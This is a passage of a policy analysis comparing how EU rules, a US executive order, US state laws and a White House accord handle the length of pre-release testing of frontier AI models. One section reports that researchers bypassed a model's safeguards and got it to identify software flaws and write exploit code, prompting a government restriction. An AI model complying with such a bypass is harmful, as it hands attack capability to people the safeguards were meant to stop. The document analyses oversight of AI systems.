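3. **Model Report.** By the time it puts the model on the market, the developer must give the AI Office a report on that model's risks, tests and safeguards, and explain why it considers the risks acceptable.

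The following calendar is for an invented company that launches its first model with systemic risk on Monday 15 March 2027. The company learns on 4 January that the model will cross the computing threshold. The calendar ignores public holidays and uses the last permitted day for each deadline.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Company opens a public call for evaluators | Its own choice |
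| 18 January | Company notifies the Commission | Two weeks after 4 January |
| 1 February | Call closes | 20 business days, as in the Code's example |
| 8 February | Evaluators receive the model | Leaves a week for contracts |
| 15 February | Company approves its framework | Four weeks after notification |
| 22 February | AI Office receives the framework | Five business days after approval |
| 8 March | Evaluators deliver their findings | 20 business days after access |
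| 15 March | Company launches the model and delivers the Model Report | Leaves a week to consider the findings |

Most of the paperwork is done while evaluators are preparing or running their tests, so it doesn't delay the launch. The testing period is the most likely cause of delay. Suppose training overruns and the evaluators don't receive the model until 22 February. If the company keeps its launch date, the evaluators have at most 15 business days and the company has no time to consider their findings. To keep both the 20 days and the week for review, it would have to launch on 29 March. Under the Code, the company could keep the original date if it could show that a shorter period was adequate for these tests.

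A serious finding has a clearer effect, because a company that can't accept the risk must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, with no limit on how long this may take.

If the AI Office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the report up to 15 business days late, which in this example would be 5 April. It must still supply an interim report without delay, justifying the release and describing any major changes in the wider risks, but that report can leave out the details of testing. The AI Office might therefore not learn how much time the evaluators had until three weeks after the model's public release.

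After launch, a developer must usually update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and must meet separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially affects the risk, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

### The objection that fixed periods delay releases

In feedback on the first draft, developers objected to strict requirements for outside testing. They said there were still few established evaluators, the testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and the system could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other groups wanted compulsory testing before release. The drafters replied that outside findings would go into the Model Report, which is due only at launch, and that developers could disagree with those findings.

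This addresses the fear of pre-approval, since models don't need the AI Office's approval before release, but it doesn't address the concern about delay. A company that launched a model every two months and started 20 business days of testing only after finishing each one would spend almost half its time waiting. Customers would also wait longer for improvements, including better safeguards.

Developers can avoid much of this delay by planning. The second draft would have required them to design and try out their tests and inform their evaluators before the final training run began. The final Code is less specific, but it calls for lighter tests at suitable points throughout development. It also doesn't require developers to repeat earlier assessments that are still valid. While evaluators test one model, engineers can work on the next. A minor update may qualify as similarly safe and need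 no outside testing.

Planning helps less with work that requires the final model, such as the last round of elicitation, and it can't prevent training from overrunning. A company can allow for overruns by announcing a launch date only after the evaluators have the model, but it then gives up some control over publicity. That seems reasonable for a few releases a year of models that could cause serious harm. The case for a full 20 days is weaker when a company makes frequent small improvements, and the Code's wording leaves room for a shorter period for these.

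Brundage estimated that a large company already taking reasonable precautions would need at most about three more employees to comply with the second draft: a programme manager, a lawyer and an engineer. He excluded the target for elicitation hours, and his estimate doesn't cover the cost of a postponed launch. He was more worried that inefficient paperwork would damage the reputation of safety work inside companies. He suggested replacing some of it by having outside assessors work inside a company for a week every few months. METR's staff now have more extensive access than this at Anthropic.

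A developer can also avoid delay by launching outside the EU first, because the duties depend on whether it intends to put the model on the European market. European customers would then get the model later than others. Early launches elsewhere also limit what the rules can achieve, since a criminal outside the EU could use an untested model to attack a European hospital.

### What the AI Office can do

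The AI Office could not take enforcement action during the first year of the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers under the Act:

- It can request documents and information, such as the dates on which each evaluator received a model.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied.
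- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can propose fines, which the Commission imposes, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

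The AI Office can start checking testing time with the Model Report, which must describe the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators received. Appendix 3 lists time among these resources. External evaluators can instead send this information directly to the AI Office. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out how long testing lasted even when a system card omits it. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

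The public will see less, because developers publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Evaluators who test a model after its launch have more freedom to publish. If they follow the developer's disclosure rules, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

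To justify a fine, the Commission would have to show that the developer's evaluation or handling of risk was inadequate. A short testing period would not be enough, because the legal duty comes from the Act, which doesn't set a number of days. Evidence that the developer missed a danger would make a much stronger case than evidence that testing was a week too short. The AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026, and its practice so far gives little indication of how strictly it will interpret "adequate" time.

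The AI Office's powers are also most useful after a release. It can order a company to restrict a model that runs on the company's own servers, and the company can do so quickly. For models that people can download, it would help if the AI Office received the description of testing before launch, because a recall afterward would come too late.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act. They must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply, and they can still be fined even though they never promised evaluators 20 days. The AI Office can still use the Code as a reference when it judges their methods. It will probably need to ask them more questions, since they haven't agreed to the Code's format for frameworks and reports. Signing also helps a company that faces a fine, because the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account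 when setting the amount.

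## The US executive order of June 2026: a review of up to 30 days

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review of powerful new AI models. A developer can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Congress has not given any American agency powers like those of the European AI Office.

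The 30 days are a maximum. The order doesn't guarantee the agencies any testing time or let them stop a release. The government has still influenced several launches in 2026, mostly through powers and requests outside the order.

### Who decides which models count

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but leaves officials to define them. Federal agencies must first develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, then decides which models qualify. The director must consult several other officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director.

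A review begins only if a developer comes forward. The developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition, but can't easily tell on its own because the tests are secret. The order sets no time limit for the NSA's answer, so if a developer asks late, the decision may take up part of the 30 days.

Hacking is the only ability that the order directs the agencies to benchmark. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify, whereas the European Code covers both risks.

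### When the 30 days begin and end

The order's text in the Federal Register provides for developers to give agencies access to models "up to 30 days before they plan to release such models" to partners. The period runs from the day the agencies get access to the planned date of the partner release, and the developer controls both dates. A developer that hands over a model three days before its partners get it has still acted within the order.

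Suppose a developer plans to release a model to its partners on 2 June 2027 and to the public on 30 June. If the agencies receive the model on 3 May, they have the full 30 days before the partner release. If training overruns and they don't receive it until 24 May, they have nine days, and nothing in the order postpones the partner release. The order also has no rule for what happens if tests are unfinished when the review period ends, so the developer decides whether to wait.

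The review period of up to 30 days ends when the partners get access, but some accounts wrongly say it ends at the public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for universities, makes this mistake, as does Forlini's Fortune article *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* gives the correct end point. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, does too, but it refers to "a window of 30 days", which makes the maximum sound like a fixed period.

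Under the order's wording, the agencies in the example can have the model for a month before any partner does. They could also keep testing while the partners use it, which would give them 58 days before the public release. If the review period were counted back from the public release instead, the agencies might not receive the model until 31 May, two days before the partners. The order is less clear about a model that goes straight to the public, because there is no partner release to count back from.

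### How 90 days became 30

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order at the last minute that month, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed in June allowed up to 30 days.

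The table compares the three lengths. Its last column is a rough estimate based on UK AISI's three planned tiers of testing.

| Maximum | Working days | What evaluators could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | Automated tests and some expert probing, with little time to test a repaired model |
| 30 days | About 21 | One intensive evaluation, or a lighter one followed by a retest |
| 90 days | About 64 | Some slower human studies, or several rounds of repair and retesting |

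Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE. Their argument concerns schedules rather than how long the tests take, but the delays could still matter. At the pace of Anthropic's launches in 2026, a 90-day review of one model would often have been unfinished when the next was ready. American companies also compete with increasingly capable Chinese models that anyone can download. A long review also creates a security risk because it keeps sensitive details of a model in government systems, which the Congressional Research Service warns could become a target for attackers.

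The same briefing warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and a fault found late in the review would leave the developer little time to fix it before the partner release.

The industry's objection would be stronger against a 90-day minimum. Since the review is voluntary, a developer could have offered 30 days even if the order had allowed 90. The 30-day limit still matters because it affects how much time officials feel entitled to request, and an agency that wants 60 days must now ask for twice the order's maximum.

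### The testing agreements with CAISI

The government was already testing unreleased models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them.

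The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run some tests in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Edwards's account of the terms doesn't mention a minimum testing time.

CAISI tests for more dangers than the order covers. It examines biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But it had no permanent legal basis when it signed the May agreements, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which has most of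 this testing experience, has only a consulting role.

CAISI might receive a model under its own agreement with the developer weeks before the 30-day period begins, which would give government testers more time than the order alone provides. The public can't easily tell how often this happens. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

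### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to write a framework for the reviews. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met that deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Forlini described it as a draft and said it was unclear whether the White House had finished it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had still not published it.

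Most of the known details come from unnamed people familiar with the August meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reported these:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those that the developer doesn't let people download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks.
- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release.
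- The submitted models stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs show who has used them.
- Employees have limited access to the models during the 30-day review.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, not just one agency.

Testing a near-final version avoids the doubts about checkpoints that arose with o3, but testing then starts late, when partners are probably already waiting for the model.

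Axios did not specify whose employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, suggested that the rule seemed to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also reduce the risks from internal use, which most release rules ignore. But limiting access would make each day of review more expensive, because staff could do less work with their best model. A developer could therefore save money by offering the government less time.

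The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a separate press report, based on people familiar with the discussions, that the government will review only closed models. Testing before release matters most for open models because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers Chinese open models that worry American officials. Even without the exclusion, their developers might not have volunteered for an American security review.

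### How secrecy affects monitoring

To check whether the government has the model for as long as a developer promised, an outsider would need at least three dates: when the agencies received it, when they finished testing and when the partners received it. The order doesn't require anyone to publish them. Without the framework, outsiders also can't tell whether the agencies have promised to finish by a set date, or whether a new checkpoint restarts the period.

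It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train a model to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them which methods work. But the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the rules for the 30 days and the dates of each review without revealing any test questions.

Critics with different views of regulation object to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the decision "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that the framework can't protect the public if only technology companies know what it requires. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that people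 can question its decisions, and is co-sponsoring a bill to do this.

Secrecy also affects competition. According to Nolan, only a few companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Companies that weren't invited also can't easily prepare for a review whose conditions they haven't seen.

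### No power to block, but several ways to apply pressure

The order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses a review, offers only a few days for it or releases a model before testing ends. Its third section says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue an agency for taking too long, nor could the public use it to demand a longer test.

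However, the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department can still impose export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and it used them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The government is also a large customer. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described this as an effective blacklisting, though by May the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the label. The dispute wasn't about pre-release testing, but it gives other developers reason to consider what they could lose by refusing a voluntary request.

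Officials may also influence who gets early access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House says participation is voluntary. If the report is right, officials could delay a partner release by not approving the list, which could give them more than 30 days for testing without any formal power to hold the model back.

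Lawyers have taken the order seriously even though compliance is voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed to the substantial system behind it, including the classified tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September added promises of audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

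### Claude Fable 5: a restriction after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general use, and only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

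Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said less capable models could do the same.

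Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which also ran the comparisons with other models.

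According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known time the US had used export controls in this way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Other developers can't tell from his statement what result would have been good enough.

The government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic put the total testing time at thousands of hours. The testing didn't prevent the directive, so a developer can't assume that a completed government review protects it from later restrictions. The case also gives a rough idea of how long a repair can take. The controls lasted 18 days for what Anthropic considered a minor fault, although some of that time may have been spent on discussions with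 officials. If the repair took all 18 days, a 14-day review would have ended too soon even if testers had found the fault on the first day, and a 30-day review would have been long enough only if they had found it by day 12.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. When it restored Fable 5, it promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, but did not say how many days the government would get. It also promised staff to help the evaluators.

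### Which models the government reviewed

In June, while the White House was still writing the framework, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first such request before a launch. A source said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

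OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and shared the participants' names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company objected to this kind of process, saying it kept OpenAI's best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and shouldn't become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

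Quartz (2026) wrote that the administration had approved the wider release. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, so it might have waited about as long without the government's request.

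The wait for GPT-5.6's public release came after partners had received the model, and the order's review period of up to 30 days would have ended before they received it. The government therefore affected the public release through a request that the order doesn't provide for.

| Model | What the US government did | Length of access before release | Did anyone have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Tested safeguards, then restricted access after launch | Some time in the weeks before launch; no exact figure | Users lost access; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
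| GPT-5.6, June | Previewed its capabilities and asked for a limited release | Undisclosed | The public, for 13 days after the preview began |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Received access before release | Undisclosed | No reported delay |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Discussed with Anthropic which partners could use it | Undisclosed | Partners outside the United States |

Forlini reported the Google case, and the entry for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement. The release of GPT-6 Astra was also delayed, but OpenAI attributed that delay to its own safety conditions. None of these cases shows a developer holding back a model because the 30-day period was still running.

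### American testers first

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did, Politico reported on 24 September. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got access. The official gave as a reason that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

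If one government has to finish before the other can start, the second may have little time left. For example, if a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and American agencies use the whole period, UK AISI has no time unless the developer postpones the launch. The agencies could finish early, but they have little reason to hurry because the delay harms only the British testers and the developer.

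Testing in parallel avoids this problem, and both governments helped to test Fable 5 before its June launch. But parallel testing also lets another country's officials learn about a model's abilities, and perhaps about flaws in American software, before American agencies can respond. Giving American agencies a few days' head start on the most urgent hacking tests could reduce this risk and still leave UK AISI most of the month.

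The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so developers could again give UK AISI early access. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. Developers can now give a model to both governments on the same day, though American policy could change again.

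## US state laws and the White House accord: dates for documents and audits

The federal review of new models is voluntary, but three American states have passed binding laws on the most advanced ones. California's took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same day. All three set dates for publishing documents, and Illinois's also requires a yearly audit, but none sets a minimum testing period.

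A testing period can still become binding in these states, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. If a developer commits in its framework to giving evaluators 20 days but gives them only 10, the state can seek a penalty.

### What must exist by the day of release

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ basic computing operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

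California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The ten subjects the framework must cover include the capability thresholds the company uses, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model, but they don't include the length of testing.

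The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model, so readers may have no time to examine the report before launch. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but not when they had access. A smaller company that trains a frontier model only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

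Deployment triggers the deadline for this report, and SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party for use. Access for evaluation doesn't count, so a developer can give METR a model to evaluate without having to produce the report. A preview for selected partners, like OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, probably counts, so the report would be due before the public launch.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same two documents. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement is therefore a condition for release, but it is unrelated to testing and lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state has opened an online portal where companies must register by 1 January 2027, according to The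 Paypers, a trade publication.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure statement like New York's from 2027, and a published framework and an auditor from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports too, but the act sets no separate date for them, so they may be required from January 2027. The difference probably matters little in practice, because large developers already publish such reports for California.

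| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Due before release | Framework | Framework and disclosure statement | Disclosure statement; framework from 2028 |
| Due by release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Clock trigger | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The same; for the disclosure statement, developing or operating a model in the state | The same as New York; for the audit, 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, if later |
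| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | The same as New York |
| Minimum testing period | None | None | None |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 hours. If a launch doubled that revenue, launching a day early would bring in enough to cover California's maximum penalty. The European Union could fine the same company up to €15 million. New York's original act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but lawmakers cut both amounts by 90% in 2026, according to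 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

All three laws also require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose the alternative schedule, but New York and Illinois must agree to it. The company only has to summarise existing assessments, not run new tests each quarter as Anthropic's old three-month rule required.

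### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is itself a violation. New York and Illinois use almost the same words. The state can therefore hold a company to whatever it chose to promise, without having to decide how much testing is enough.

Suppose a large developer's framework promises external evaluators at least 20 business days with the release version before deployment, counted from the first day of usable access. The evaluators receive the model on Monday 1 March 2027, and the company releases it on 15 March. Ignoring public holidays, the evaluators had ten business days, and the company should have waited until at least 29 March to keep its promise. To prove a violation, the Attorney General needs the text of the framework, the date of access and the date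 of release. The company could owe up to $1 million in California and up to another $1 million in New York. If its transparency report also claimed that it had followed the framework, the company might have broken the separate ban on materially false statements, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

Now suppose a second company keeps to the same dates, but its framework only describes how it chooses external evaluators and uses their findings, without promising them a particular amount of time. The company would comply whether it gave them ten business days or two, as long as its transparency report described their involvement honestly.

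Many frameworks will probably fall between these cases, with wording such as "adequate time". An Attorney General could argue that two days were inadequate, but the company would reply that it was entitled to decide what was adequate. New York's wording may help the state a little, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" them.

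Penalizing developers for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises evaluators 20 days and gives them 18 faces a penalty, but one that promises nothing can give them two days without penalty. Lawyers might well advise a company against promising the European Code's 20 business days in its Californian framework. Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does.

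A company can also revise its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore cut its testing promise from 20 business days to five on 1 March, launch on 15 March and publish the change by 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the public version still applied on launch day, but SB 53 doesn't specify which version applies before the change is published. Publishing changes before they took effect, as Anthropic's 2024 policy required, would remove this ambiguity.

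Even a clear breach wouldn't stop a launch, because the three acts provide for penalties afterward. None expressly lets the Attorney General block or recall a model because its developer broke a promise about testing.

### Who could check the dates

The idea behind SB 53 is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and then verify what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, makes the case for this approach. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Requiring companies to disclose evidence now can help lawmakers write better rules later. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office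 that receives the companies' risk summaries.

By this reasoning, it was sensible to leave a testing period out of the law in 2025, when nobody had good evidence about the right length. But the state will gather little evidence about testing time if companies don't have to report it. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that certain choices, including how detailed a framework must be, will shape how California manages risks for years. If a framework promises "20 business days from first access to the release version" rather than "sufficient time", an outsider can check the promise against two dates.

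California has few ways to find those dates without the company's help. A California Legislature analysis says SB 53's drafters chose a "very light-touch approach" after the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Earlier proposals had included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and they might well know when the evaluators got access. The protection doesn't clearly extend to the evaluators, who work for other organisations and may have signed confidential contracts.

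New York's new DIGIT office will oversee large developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks, The Paypers reports. The centre will also evaluate advanced AI systems, but the RAISE Act doesn't oblige any company to give it a model before release. The act lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements. DIGIT could probably use this power to make companies publish the dates on which evaluators received a model and delivered their findings. This would cost little and wouldn't require the office to decide how long testing should take. A minimum testing period would be harder to justify as a reporting rule.

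From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The other two states have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. This should cover access logs and evaluators' contracts if the framework promises a testing period, although the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

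The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the developer follow its framework. The report will come late for anyone interested in a particular launch, because the act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for completing the audit. After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a company releases a model in January 2028, hires its first auditor that December and receives the report at the end of March 2029, the public may not learn until late April, 15 months after the release, that the company broke a testing commitment. If the framework sets no testing period, the auditor cannot check whether the developer followed one.

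### The White House accord and its milestones

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Officials call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the description that the administration preferred. According to Crowell & Moring, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

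- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for example for dangerous cyber or biological abilities;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

None of the four is a testing period. The original accord also lacked dates, but officials met the signatories on 3 December to set some. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement, which uses different verbs for different milestones.

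| Date | Milestone | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed" to do it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" to do it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | They "committed" to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord | They "will aim" to do it |

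The first three are voluntary commitments, while the board meeting is only a target. The meeting is the easiest of the four to arrange, so it is odd that it has the weakest wording. Perhaps some companies still have to appoint independent directors or set up the committee.

Companies must also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will have to measure. The signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, because rivals would be agreeing on how to run their businesses. The milestones include no date for the first audit report, so a company could hire its auditor on time and release several models before the auditor has reported on any of them.

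Checking falls mainly to the internal team, the auditor and the board committee, all of whom the company chooses. The public can see whether a company has announced its process for internal controls, but not whether an auditor has started work or a committee has met, unless somebody discloses this. The government's own check so far is to meet the signatories. In the statement that Reuters reported, the White House named no agency to verify the milestones and no penalty for missing one. A separate government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October. That would be 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestone. The task force could include in its report which companies had met their dates.

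State law could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company commits in its published framework to having the auditor or board committee described in the accord, California and New York law require it to keep that commitment. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might also violate the states' ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Proposals for stronger powers

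California may add to its own law. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, Varona (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. A safety standard could specify how much time evaluators need, or at least require developers to record how much they had. The legislature would have to pass a bill before any of the recommendations bound a company. Laws that the governor signed in October create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, which could help the state if it later adopts audits like Illinois's.

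Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills on mandatory audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require strong internal risk management and independent evaluation. None of the bills has become law, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Under the terms described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. Confidentiality terms in evaluators'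 contracts would probably not override this legal duty.

The government could also stop a release, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

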